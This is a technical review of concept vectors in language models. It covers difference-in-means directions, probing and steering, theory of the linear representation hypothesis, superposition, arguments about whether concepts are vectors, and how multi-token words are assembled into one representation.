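# Concept vectors: whether a language model represents a whole concept as one direction, and what that direction captures

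## What a concept vector is and how it differs from token-level features

A concept vector is a list of numbers that researchers use to stand for a concept, such as grief, honesty or rings in algebra, inside a language model. They compute it from the model's internal states on texts about the concept, then use it to measure how strongly the concept is present in a new text or to push the model's output toward the concept. This practice assumes that the model represents the whole concept as one direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, whichever words express it. The main alternative is that the model has only features tied to particular words, and that the vector is an average of those features.

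### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer revises every list, drawing on the lists at earlier positions in the text. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the current position to score every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next.

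An activation is the list of numbers a model produces at one token position after one layer. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines Qwen3.5-9B-Base, where each activation has 4,096 numbers and is therefore a point in 4,096-dimensional space. Because layers mix information across positions, the activation at a full stop can carry information about the whole paragraph before it. Activations can therefore carry information about grief even when the text doesn't contain the word "grief".

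A direction is a vector of length one in this space. Multiplying an activation and a direction entry by entry and adding up the products gives how far the activation extends along that direction. The cosine of two vectors compares their directions regardless of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

### The difference in means

The usual recipe for a concept vector needs two sets of texts and a subtraction:

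v = mean(concept texts) − mean(other texts)

Each mean averages the activations at one layer, so a model with 36 layers yields 36 vectors for the same concept. Researchers also have to choose which tokens to use. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) averages over all the tokens of a story after the first 50, while *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) uses the activation at the last token of each text. An older method trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets and uses its weights as the vector.

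A made-up model with three-dimensional activations shows what the subtraction does. Two texts about grief have activations (4,2,1) and (2,2,1), with mean (3,2,1). Two other texts have activations (0,0,1) and (0,2,1), with mean (0,1,1). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives v = (3,1,0). The third coordinate cancels because it is the same in all four texts. The first coordinate, which represents grief, is the largest in v, as it should be.

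The second coordinate is formality, which is unrelated to grief. The grief texts happened to be more formal than the others, so v points partly in the direction of formality. Take a very formal text with no grief in it, such as a letter about parking permits, at (0,4,1). Its score is its extent along v, which is 4 divided by the length of v, or 4/√10, about 1.26. The two grief texts score about 4.43 and 2.53, so the letter scores half as high as the milder grief text.

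Matching the texts would fix this. If both of the other texts had been as formal as the grief texts, v would have been (3,0,0). Scherbakov and colleagues match their texts by having a language model write a shared setup and then two stories from it, one expressing the concept and one expressing its opposite. The choice of opposite also affects the vector. Contrasting courage with cowardice would give a different vector from contrasting it with recklessness, so Scherbakov and colleagues treat the pair, not the concept alone, as what determines the direction.

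When there are many concepts to compare, matching every text is impractical, and a single set of "other texts" causes a different trouble. Suppose the concepts are all mathematical and the other texts are about cooking and law. Every vector will then contain a large helping of "this is mathematics". Gangloff measured the effect in four models: with a single baseline, vectors for different mathematical concepts had an average cosine of 0.68 to 0.84, so they were close to parallel, and a text about one concept scored nearly as high on an unrelated one. The remedy is centring. For each concept c, one subtracts the average of all the concepts' means:

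v_c = mean(texts about c) − average of the means of all concepts

The centred vectors sum to zero and so cannot all point the same way. Their average cosine in Gangloff's models fell to about 0.

Centring removes only what the concepts share, so it does not remove a quirk in the texts of one concept, such as formality in the example. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on ten concepts with a training set deliberately built so that about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics. The centred vector then had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so it mostly represented the topic, and its score for steering the model's output fell by 46%. Removing the topic direction by hand restored the score, which is strong evidence that this direction caused the drop. Image models have the same problem. *ConceptBasis*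 (2026) describes an axis for airplanes that also captures sky, and proposes estimating all concepts jointly so that each is credited only with what the others do not explain.

### Reading and writing

Projecting an activation onto the vector to estimate how present the concept is, as with the scores above, is reading. Many papers call it probing. Writing, or steering, goes the other way: while the model generates text, one adds the vector to its activations,

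new activation = old activation + α · (typical activation length) · v/|v|

where α sets the strength. Scherbakov and colleagues, for example, test strengths of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. The scaling makes α comparable between layers, whose activations differ in size.

When another feature leaks into a concept vector, it affects writing the concept into the model's activations as well as reading it from them. In the three-dimensional example, moving the neutral text (0, 2, 1) three units along v takes it to about (2.85, 2.95, 1), which adds about 2.85 units of grief but also 0.95 units of unwanted formality.

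A vector that works for reading a concept may not work for writing it, and vice versa. For example, a vector may track a concept well because it captures something that correlates with the concept, while the later layers respond to something else. Gangloff points out that the directions that read a concept and those that write it need not overlap much.

### Three things that go by the name of token-level features

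The alternative to a concept vector is a token-level feature, a unit of representation tied to one token or a few. Researchers use the term for three different things, and evidence about one does not carry over to the others.

A vocabulary direction is the direction at a given layer that most raises the score of one particular token as output. Gangloff calls it a writing vector and computes it with the Jacobian lens, which averages how small changes at that layer affect the final layer. Each token has its own vocabulary direction, so there is one for "ring", but strictly there is none for a name of several tokens, such as "metric space". For such names, Gangloff uses the first token's direction as a proxy.

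A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called an SAE latent, has a direction and a strength that varies with the input. Wang and colleagues use a dictionary of 65,536 latents, of which about 128 are active at a time. Some latents fire on only a few tokens. Wang and colleagues describe one that fires on "wait", both where a model is backtracking in its reasoning and in text that involves no reasoning. It doesn't detect the backtracking in a sentence such as "The route is blocked; let's return and try another".

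Many SAE latents are broader than token-level features. Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 latents from a standard SAE and found that 17.2% represented a stable higher-level concept. The share was 34.8% when they trained the SAE on averages over spans of text. The remaining latents in both SAEs aren't necessarily token-level, because some may have no consistent theme. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) divides the dictionary into one block of latents for meaning that persists across tokens and another for token-specific detail.

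Word statistics are not inside the model at all. They describe the texts. Gangloff's version counts the words and pairs of consecutive words in each text, ignoring filler such as "the" and "of", and gives each term the weight

(1 + log n) · (1 + log((1 + N)/(1 + d)))

where n is the number of times the term occurs in the text, N the number of texts and d the number of texts that contain the term. Words that are frequent here and rare elsewhere get the most weight. A further step compresses the result to 512 numbers, so that texts on the same subject come out close together even when they share no words. One can then compute "concept vectors" from these numbers by exactly the same subtraction. They make a useful control. If they do a job as well as the vectors from the model, success at that job is no evidence that the model's vector holds anything beyond vocabulary.

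### Three pictures of how a concept might sit in a model

In the first picture, grief has one direction. The more grief a text conveys, the further its activation extends along that direction, regardless of the words used. Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, states two assumptions behind this picture. The first is that the activations of different concepts are linearly separable, so a flat boundary can divide them. The second is that a concept's activations are similar enough for a single vector to capture most of its meaning. Walker notes that the second assumption has received much less scrutiny than the first.

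The second picture has no grief direction, only a set of token-level features: one for "funeral", one for "widow", one for "ashes". It is easy to suppose that a concept vector could not exist in such a model. But it would. Write each activation as a sum of feature directions d₁, d₂, … with strengths x₁, x₂, …. Averages of sums are sums of averages, so the difference in means is

v = Σ (mean of xᵢ on grief texts − mean of xᵢ on other texts) · dᵢ

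This is a well-defined vector, and it would score new texts about grief highly because they tend to use the same words. So even if the recipe returns a vector that detects the concept, that does not favour the first picture over the second. To tell them apart, we can test the vector on a text full of grief with none of the usual vocabulary, and on an undertaker's price list, which has some of the vocabulary but no grief.

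A third possibility is that the concept occupies a region or a curved surface that no single direction describes. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divide the activation space into as many as 32,000 regions. They describe each activation by the region it falls in and its position along ten directions specific to that region. A broad theme such as emotions covers several neighbouring regions. A curved set of points that represents the values of a concept is called a concept manifold. For example, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) shows that the days of the week lie on a circle.

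Each of these pictures can be partly right, and no single one is likely to hold for every concept in every model. Shafran and colleagues found narrow regions centred on a single token, such as "National", and broad ones covering films of many genres. When they used more regions, those in Gemma-2-2B became mostly narrow, while those in Llama-3.1-8B stayed mostly broad.

### Four questions that are easy to run together

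A concept vector raises four questions: whether one can read the concept from it, whether the model uses what it picks out, whether one dimension is enough to represent the concept, and whether the vector captures the whole concept. Answering yes to one does not settle the others.

Reading is the easiest to test, but its results are also easy to over-interpret. A probe (a small classifier trained on activations) can succeed because it has learned the task itself, not because the model's activations already represent the concept. This risk grows with the complexity of the probe. A linear probe can also fail even though the information is there, because it may be in a form the probe cannot extract. For example, a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure better than linear ones did.

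Whether the model uses the information takes an intervention to find out. One changes the activation and watches the output.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separates two claims about the geometry of features that often share a name. One is that features are one-dimensional. The other is that they behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and that a more intense feature is the same vector made longer. A multidimensional feature, such as a circle of weekdays, can still behave linearly because each day has its own ray from the centre. Olah considers linearity the more fundamental property because most methods would still work if some features turned out to be multidimensional, but not if features didn't combine by addition.

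Even if a vector reliably detects grief in text and the model uses that vector, it can still miss much of what the model represents about grief, such as that it follows a loss. This gap is easier to see in mathematics, where concepts have exact definitions. A vector for "ring" might identify texts about rings without encoding the fact that every field is a ring.

### The linear representation hypothesis

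All this work is based on the linear representation hypothesis, that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) points out that the usual wording covers both a strong claim, that networks represent all the features they use as linear directions, and a weak claim, that they represent some of them that way.

Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. More examples of linear features do not establish the strong form, because researchers find the features that their methods can find. Some of a network's knowledge might also be implicit. For example, it could play legal knight moves through a collection of circuits and rules of thumb, with no direction that represents how knights move.

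*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts 612 papers that use the term "linear representation hypothesis", 447 of them from 2025 alone, and questions whether it names a hypothesis. The strong form, that all features are linear, can be proved false, and the survey regards circular features and other non-linear cases as counterexamples. The weak form, that some features are linear, can't be refuted this way, because a defender can reply that any non-linear feature was never one of the "some".

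A testable claim that a model represents a feature as one direction has to name the model, the layer, the feature and the data, because the result changes with each. In a small network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes classified pieces as "black or white" with only 62–75% accuracy, but as "mine or yours" with 99% accuracy. Results also depend on the test data. One set of word embeddings gave the right answer for 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one.

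It must also be clear whether the claim concerns formation or use. Formation is the step from the text to the activation, where the question is whether the feature becomes linearly readable. Use is the step from the activation to the output, where the question is whether the model relies on the feature. Lee and colleagues formalize this in their Definition 4, which assumes a fixed model, a location in it, a distribution of texts, and a feature. The feature consists of a set of labels, a rule y(x) that gives the correct label for each text x, a loss that measures errors, and a tolerance ε. The activation is written h(x).

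- Formation: the model represents the feature linearly if there are a matrix W and an offset b such that the average loss of W·h(x) + b, compared with y(x), is at most ε.
- Use: given such a representation, the model uses it if a specified intervention on h(x) produces the corresponding change in the output.

The formation claim holds in the grief example, because a threshold of 2 on the score along v separates both grief texts from the other three. If we add an extremely formal text without grief, at (0,8,1), it scores 2.53, the same as the milder grief text, so no threshold on v can separate the two. The formation claim still holds, because the definition requires only that some W exist, and a W that uses only the first coordinate makes no errors. A model can therefore represent a concept linearly even when the difference-in-means vector for that concept is a poor one.

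The definition also allows more than one direction, since W may have many rows. If the days of the week are represented as seven points spaced around a circle, they are linearly readable by this standard, with one row for each day, even though the survey lists circular features among the non-linear cases. A claim that a single direction is enough needs the added condition that W has a single row.

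## Theory: why training might give a concept its own direction

Training adjusts a language model to predict the next token. That task does not explicitly require a direction for grief or any other concept, so if models have such directions, something in the training or architecture must favour them. The clearest candidate is the last step of the computation, which is linear whatever the earlier layers do.

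### What the output rule implies

Call the activation after the final layer λ(x), where x is the text so far. The model also holds a fixed vector γ(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. It scores each token by the dot product λ(x)·γ(y), the sum of the entry-by-entry products, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax rule:

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / (sum of exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)) over all tokens y′)

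Dividing the probability of "queen" by the probability of "king" cancels the sum. Taking the logarithm then gives the log-odds of the two words:

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

Adding a vector v to λ(x) changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by v·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). This shift doesn't depend on x, so it is the same in every context, but the resulting change in probability depends on where the log-odds start. For example, if the choice is between these two words and the shift is 3, log-odds of −2 become 1, and the probability of "queen" rises from 0.12 to 0.73. In a text where the log-odds start at 4, they become 7, and the probability rises only from 0.98 to 0.999.

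This works for any two tokens, even "queen" and "carburettor", so it doesn't yet give a direction for gender. For that, v must also favour "woman" over "man" and "actress" over "actor". One vector will do all of this if the differences γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and so on point the same way, but the softmax rule doesn't guarantee that they do.

### Counterfactual pairs and the causal inner product

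Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, turn this condition into a definition. They treat a concept as a factor that can vary while everything else stays fixed, such as the gender of the person or the language of the text. Two words that differ only in that factor, such as "king" and "queen", form a counterfactual pair. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot vary freely in both.

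Researchers had used "linear representation" in three senses. In the subspace sense, the differences between counterfactual pairs all lie along one direction. In the measurement sense, a linear probe can read the concept. In the intervention sense, adding a vector changes the concept without changing others. Park and colleagues prove connections between the three.

The output rule implies that if all the gender pairs differ along one direction γ_W, the log-odds of the feminine word are λ(x)·γ_W times a positive number that depends on the pair. Projecting the activation onto γ_W therefore measures the model's log-odds, up to that factor. A probe trained on text can be less accurate. For example, if French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe for French would pick up some masculinity, just as the grief vector picked up formality. A direction computed from word pairs like "king"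 and "roi" would avoid this, because both words in the pair are masculine.

Intervention is harder, because a good steering vector for gender has to leave the language unchanged. A made-up model with four words and two dimensions shows the problem:

| Token | γ |
|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) |
| queen | (1, 0) |
| roi | (1, 1) |
| reine | (2, 1) |

The gender difference is (1, 0) in both languages, and the language difference is (1, 1) for both genders. Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, but it also raises the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by 1, which makes the model more likely to switch to French. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1 and leaves those of "roi" over "king" unchanged. So the direction for reading gender is (1, 0), while the direction for writing it is (1, −1), and the cosine between them is only 0.71.

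The awkward coordinates are in a sense to blame, but the training objective does not favor better ones. If we multiply every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse of A's transpose, all the dot products stay the same, and so do all the probabilities. Another set of coordinates would put "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0), "roi" at (0, 1) and "reine" at (1, 1). The two concepts would then be perpendicular, in a model with exactly the same outputs. The training objective therefore does not fix the cosine between two concept directions at the final layer, so any cosine reported there needs careful interpretation.

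Park and colleagues replace the ordinary dot product with a causal inner product, under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular by definition. They estimate it as

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ · Cov(γ)⁻¹ · b

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, with each token in the vocabulary counted once. The idea is that learning that a randomly drawn word is French tells one little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. In the four-word model, the inverse covariance matrix has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). Under it, the product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 0, as intended. Multiplying the matrix by the reading direction (1, 0) gives (4, −4), which is the writing direction. Park and colleagues prove that a causal inner product does this in general, provided that there are enough separable concepts to span the space.

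Requiring perpendicularity leaves as many free numbers in their formula as there are dimensions, and Park and colleagues set them to 1 without a principle that singles out this value. They tested the account on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and, according to Lee and colleagues, found directions for gender, translation, plurals and country–capital pairs, but not for the relation of part to whole. The directions for separable concepts were nearly perpendicular, but this is weaker support because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are too.

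### Why training might line the pairs up

Park and colleagues work out what follows if the pairs are parallel. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) ask why the pairs would be parallel. They model text as generated by hidden yes-or-no concepts. For example, the words "The ruler of a kingdom is a" establish that the next word is royal but leave gender open, and the value of the gender concept then determines whether the word is "king" or "queen".

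Suppose first that gender is independent of all other concepts, so that the odds of a feminine word are the same in every context that leaves gender open. A model that has learned these odds satisfies

λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = λ(x)·(γ(woman) − γ(man))

for all such contexts x. The two differences can then diverge only along directions that none of these contexts uses. In the rest of the space they are equal, and hence parallel. Real text rarely meets the condition, as the odds of "she" after a sentence about a nurse and after one about a general are not the same. For dependent concepts, Jiang and colleagues can show only that the differences lie in a subspace of few dimensions.

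Their other argument does not assume independence. It relies on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in small steps. Some contexts fully determine gender. After "Her Majesty the", the probability of "king" should be close to zero, and making it exactly zero would require infinite log-odds. Training therefore keeps lengthening the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen". This part of the task has the form of a classification problem, and by a known theorem the direction of the difference converges to the one that separates the two kinds of context by the widest margin. The same contexts separate "man" from "woman", so the difference between their vectors converges to the same direction, and the cosine between the two differences tends to 1.

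The proof holds the activations fixed while the token vectors change, but real training changes both. It also covers only one part of the training problem. Simulations make the result more credible, because linear structure appeared even when Jiang and colleagues generated the dependencies between concepts at random. They also argue that gradient descent tends to make the directions of independent concepts nearly perpendicular under the ordinary dot product. This would explain why ordinary cosines are often informative even though the training objective does not determine them.

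Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop two restrictions. Concepts may have more than two values, and different concepts may produce the same text. They prove an identifiability result, which is a theorem that the data determine the hidden quantities up to some stated transformation. For an ideally trained model,

λ(x) ≈ A·ℓ(x) + b

where A is a fixed matrix, b a fixed vector, and ℓ(x) a list of log-probabilities given the text x, one for each combination of concept values. The approximation requires the token vectors to be diverse enough to span the space. It also requires that a text and its next token together nearly settle the concepts, and that certain tokens differ little in what each reveals about the concepts on its own.

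If this is right, a text that makes grief more probable and changes nothing else moves the activation by A times the change in the log-probabilities. The activation would then track how certain it is that the text concerns grief, which is not the same as how intense the grief is. Reading the concept back from the activation requires reversing A, which is generally impossible because twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, while an activation may have 4,096 numbers. Reversal becomes possible under further assumptions. For instance, if the twenty concepts are independent given the text, the log-probabilities of all the combinations vary along at most 40 dimensions.

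### Economy and superposition

A less formal argument is that giving a concept its own direction saves the model from repeating work. The sentence "Her chair stayed empty at Christmas" conveys grief, though no single word in it is about grief. If an early layer detects the grief and records it along one direction, every later part of the model can read it with one dot product. Without such a direction, each of those parts has to detect the combination of "chair", "empty" and "Christmas" separately, as well as every other way of expressing grief.

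A concept direction saves computation when the model works out the concept once and uses the result many times. Reading the direction with one dot product is not itself a saving, because a single dot product can also add up features for "funeral", "widow" and "ashes". A separate direction is therefore most useful when adding up the word features does not reveal the concept and many later parts of the model need it. It is unclear how strongly training responds to such savings. Lee and colleagues describe as largely speculative the idea that networks tend to use information that takes little computation to retrieve.

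A model has room for far more concept directions than it has dimensions if the directions may overlap slightly. A space of 4,096 dimensions holds only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. But two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of only about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in size, and a standard bound from probability theory shows that more than 10¹⁷ directions fit with every pairwise cosine below 0.2. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

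Superposition causes interference, because reading along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other active feature that overlaps with it. If 100 other features are active at strength 1 and their directions are random, the overlaps partly cancel, and the typical error is √100/64, or 0.16. That is tolerable if the feature being read also has strength 1. With 10,000 other active features, the typical error would be 1.6, and the reading would be useless. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at a time.

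Even with 100 features, the overlaps in an unlucky combination can all add up to an error of about 1.6. A single linear map that must read back every combination therefore needs a large width. Shi and colleagues report that this width has to grow almost with the square of the number of active features. Methods that search for the sparsest set of features behind an activation need a width that grows only in proportion to that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

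A non-linear readout helps even when two features share one dimension. If one feature pushes the activation up, the other pushes it down, and both are rare, they seldom occur together. Setting negative values to zero then recovers the first feature almost perfectly, and doing the same after flipping the activation's sign recovers the second. Any linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained. A model can therefore store and use a concept that a linear probe recovers poorly.

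Superposition explains how a model's representation space can have room for a direction for every concept, but the same space would also have room for a direction for every token.

### Whether human concepts are vectors

Cognitive scientists have long argued over how people represent concepts, and some now favour vectors. Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, propose that a concept, such as "accordion" or "things to save from a fire", is a point in a space of perhaps thousands or millions of dimensions. Meaning comes from the distances and angles between points and from the computations that use them, not from any coordinate in isolation.

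Much of their case is that vectors can account for what rival theories of concepts each explain separately. People accept "a robin is a bird" faster than "a goose is a bird", which fits a space where robins lie closer than geese to birds in general. The psychologist Roger Shepard developed a method for placing items in a space according to how similar people judge them to be. Applied to colours, it recovers the colour wheel. Vectors can also represent relations, as when the step from "apple" to "apples" resembles the step from "car" to "cars". A single stored vector could serve many tasks, with a different projection for each.

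This is weaker support for concept vectors in language models than the title suggests. A point with thousands of coordinates can hold a lot of information about grief, but measuring along a concept vector gives only one number. Piantadosi and colleagues also cite the success of language models as part of their evidence, so their argument is not fully independent evidence about those models.

Hernández Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, describes a family of theories in which a point represents an object and a region, rather than a direction, represents a concept. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors adds that the region for a natural property is convex, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. For example, if two shades are both red, so is every shade between them. Hernández Conde disputes that requirement.

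The two geometries are more similar than they look. One simple way to get convex regions is to give each concept a prototype, or typical example, and assign every object to the nearest prototype. With two prototypes, the boundary is flat and perpendicular to the line between them. If the prototypes are the mean activation on other texts and the mean activation on grief texts, the difference-in-means vector runs from the first to the second, and the grief region is everything beyond a threshold along that vector. In the three-dimensional example with grief and formality, the threshold is 6/√10, or about 1.90, which separates the grief texts from the formal letter.

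A direction with a threshold thus defines a simple convex region. When the space is divided among several concepts, each with its own prototype, a concept's region can have many flat sides, in which case no single direction describes it.

People would also place the same concept at different points. In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz and Buehler (2026) asked 125 people for short definitions of concepts and used a language model to convert each definition into a vector. The vectors grouped by concept even when the definitions left out the word itself, but different people's vectors for the same concept were spread out. Using these differences, a simple classifier predicted people's judgments of what falls under a concept with 63.0% accuracy, where chance was 50% and people's own consistency set a ceiling of 89.3%. A concept vector averages over many writers, which removes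 this variation.

### The objection from compositional structure

An older objection is that points or regions alone can't represent thoughts, because the parts of a thought have definite roles. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argue that mental representations need combinatorial structure, as sentences have. Their main evidence is systematicity, the fact that anyone who can think that the widow comforted the priest can also think that the priest comforted the widow. Combinatorial structure explains this because it lets a system build both thoughts from the same parts. If a system only has "widow", "priest" and "comfort" active at the same time, it doesn't distinguish the two thoughts. Simply adding concept vectors has this flaw, because the sum is the same in any order.

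Vector-symbolic architectures, which Piantadosi and colleagues present as an answer, add an operation that binds a concept to a role. Give each role and each concept a random vector, and bind the two by multiplying them entry by entry, written ⊙. Leaving the verb aside, the first thought becomes

s = agent ⊙ widow + patient ⊙ priest

and swapping the two people gives a different vector. To find out who did the comforting, divide s by the agent vector, entry by entry. The result is the widow vector plus (patient ⊙ priest)/agent, which is noise nearly perpendicular to every vector in the vocabulary. With 4,096 random entries of +1 or −1, the result has a cosine of about 0.71 with "widow" and about 0 with "priest". Similar constructions can encode lists, trees and logic.

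This shows that vectors can carry compositional structure, but not that trained language models use this method. Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge that random vectors make "widow" no more similar to "widower" than to "carburettor", which loses the geometry that made vectors attractive for concepts. They suggest that different tasks might use different projections of a shared vector, but do not work out the details.

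Fodor and Pylyshyn also anticipated this kind of answer. They accept that a network can implement a system of structured symbols, but argue that the symbols would then explain the thinking and the network would only be the machinery. Piantadosi and colleagues want vectors to unify the symbolic and graded sides of concepts. Their claim is about representations and algorithms rather than the neural hardware that implements them.

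The objection limits what we can expect a concept's direction to capture. A grief direction and a widow direction can both be strongly active in a text, but you can't tell from their sum whether the widow is grieving or someone is grieving for her. A model that distinguishes the two cases must also represent the difference in some other way.

### Where the proofs stop

The results of Park, Jiang and Liu and their colleagues all concern λ(x), the activation just before the output, but in experiments, linear structure is usually clearest in earlier layers. In their survey, Lee and colleagues cite a study of six traits, including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, in which reading and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. Linear structure for sentiment and political perspective is also clearest in the middle layers. The non-linear representations in the survey appeared most often at the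 last layer, even though the theory implies linearity there.

The output rule cannot fill this gap, because thirteen non-linear layers still process the result after a vector is added at layer 15. The shift in the log-odds therefore depends on the text. Gangloff's Jacobian lens averages over that dependence but does not remove it. Lee and colleagues list the strength of linear structure in the middle layers as an open problem.

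Many concepts also lack counterfactual pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) gives the example of truthfulness. "The earth is flat" is untrue, but no single token makes it untrue. Even a good pair can be ambiguous. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and their rank as playing cards.

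Nguyen and Leng instead compare activations on contrasting prompts. They assume that the differences, each scaled to length one, scatter around the concept's true direction. The best estimate is then the direction of the sum of these scaled differences. If the differences have equal lengths before scaling, this is the direction of the difference in means, so the assumption statistically justifies the usual method.

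Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, use a different method that also needs no pairs. They define a concept by a linear condition on a hidden representation, so "red with intensity b" covers everything whose projection onto a certain vector equals b. "Small dark red objects" takes two such conditions. They prove that sufficiently varied data sets determine the concepts up to linear transformations, and that n one-dimensional concepts need only about n + 2 data sets. Both papers extend the theory to concepts like truthfulness, but neither can explain why such a concept would be linear, because both assume that it is.

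### Linearity and word co-occurrence

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found that relations a model has learned equally well can differ in how linear they are, which suggests that next-token training by itself does not make everything linear. They studied 24 factual relations, such as the one that links France to Paris. For each relation, they fitted a single linear map from the activation of the subject, "France", in a middle layer to the final activation that produces the object, "Paris". They then used the map to edit the subject's activation and counted how often the model switched to the intended new answer.

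The success rate correlated more strongly with how often the subject and object had appeared together in the training data (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Success rates exceeded 90% once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. Merullo and colleagues could follow the training of the OLMo models, and found that how early a relation reached that count made little difference.

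The relation between stars and their constellations is the exception. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, but the edits succeeded only 44% of the time. These pairs had co-occurred about 21 times on average. The model had evidently learned the facts in a form that one linear map does not capture.

The link between linearity and frequency is strong enough that Merullo and colleagues could use measures of linearity to estimate how often the objects had occurred in GPT-J's training data. Their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% for estimates from the model's output probabilities. All of this evidence is correlational, because they did not retrain a model with the frequencies changed. It also concerns maps between pairs of things, which need a whole matrix, so the frequency thresholds may not apply to a vector for a single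 concept such as grief.

Word co-occurrence could produce such structure. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) starts from word2vec, an older method that gives each word one vector based on the words around it. The main patterns in a table of how often words appear together determine these vectors. Words that are close in WordNet, a database that arranges meanings in a hierarchy, appear together more often than distant ones, and the paper derives a hierarchical geometry from this.

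*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) finds related effects in transformers, the networks behind current language models. The geometry survives large changes to how often the words concerned appear together, because it also depends on how they co-occur with many other words. For example, even if no text mentioned January and July together, their different associations with words like "snow" and "beach" would still separate their representations. A concept can therefore acquire an orderly geometry from word co-occurrence, so finding that geometry in a model does not show that the model represents anything beyond vocabulary.

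## Tracing and construction: how several tokens become one representation

The theory so far has dealt with whole words such as "king" and "queen", but many words enter a model in pieces. The tokenizer of Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means "north" or "east". It splits "Eiffel Tower" into "E", "iff", "el" and "Tower". Models still use such words and names correctly, so they must somewhere combine the pieces into a representation of the whole. Researchers have traced how ordinary models do this, and have also built models that work directly on larger units.

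### Token erasure

The last token of a word or name is the natural place to look for its representation. A model processes text from left to right, so at "Space" it cannot yet distinguish the Space Needle from *Space Jam*. The name is complete only at the end of "Needle", and earlier studies found that facts about a named thing collect at that position.

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, asked whether the activation there also records which tokens made up the name. For each layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, they trained separate linear probes to predict the current token, each of the three before it, and the next one. They then tested the probes on names in factual prompts such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica", using only the prompts that each model completed correctly (5,063 for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b).

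At the last token of a name, the probes' accuracy on the current and previous tokens fell sharply in the early layers. For example, at "Wars" in "Star Wars", a probe soon recovers neither "Star" nor "Wars". Other tokens, including earlier ones in the same names, did not show this drop. The pattern also appeared in names from Wikipedia and in ordinary words of several tokens. Feucht and colleagues call it erasure and interpret it as a sign that the model overwrites information about the individual tokens with a representation of the whole name or word.

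They then tried to use erasure to list the units a model uses. Their score for a sequence of tokens is the average fall, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that the probes give to the correct tokens. Falls for tokens outside the sequence lower the score. On 500 Wikipedia articles, the method found about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b. Of these, 44.9% were multi-token words or names, but the method found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the sequences were words or names, though others were plausible units such as "thank you for your understanding". Erasure is therefore clear on average but detects individual units poorly. The method is also hard to evaluate, because there is no list of the units a model uses.

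### The inner lexicon

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) looked for what replaces the information erased from the last token. It first tested whether Llama-2-7b distinguishes words from nonsense, using 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and as many nonwords. The nonwords were made by shuffling the tokens of the real words, while keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. A classifier that labels each last-token activation by its four nearest neighbours was close to chance in the first layers and reached 89% accuracy at layer 13. Using the second-to-last token of longer words instead, it reached only 61%. This suggests that the classifier was detecting completed words, and not just common sequences of tokens.

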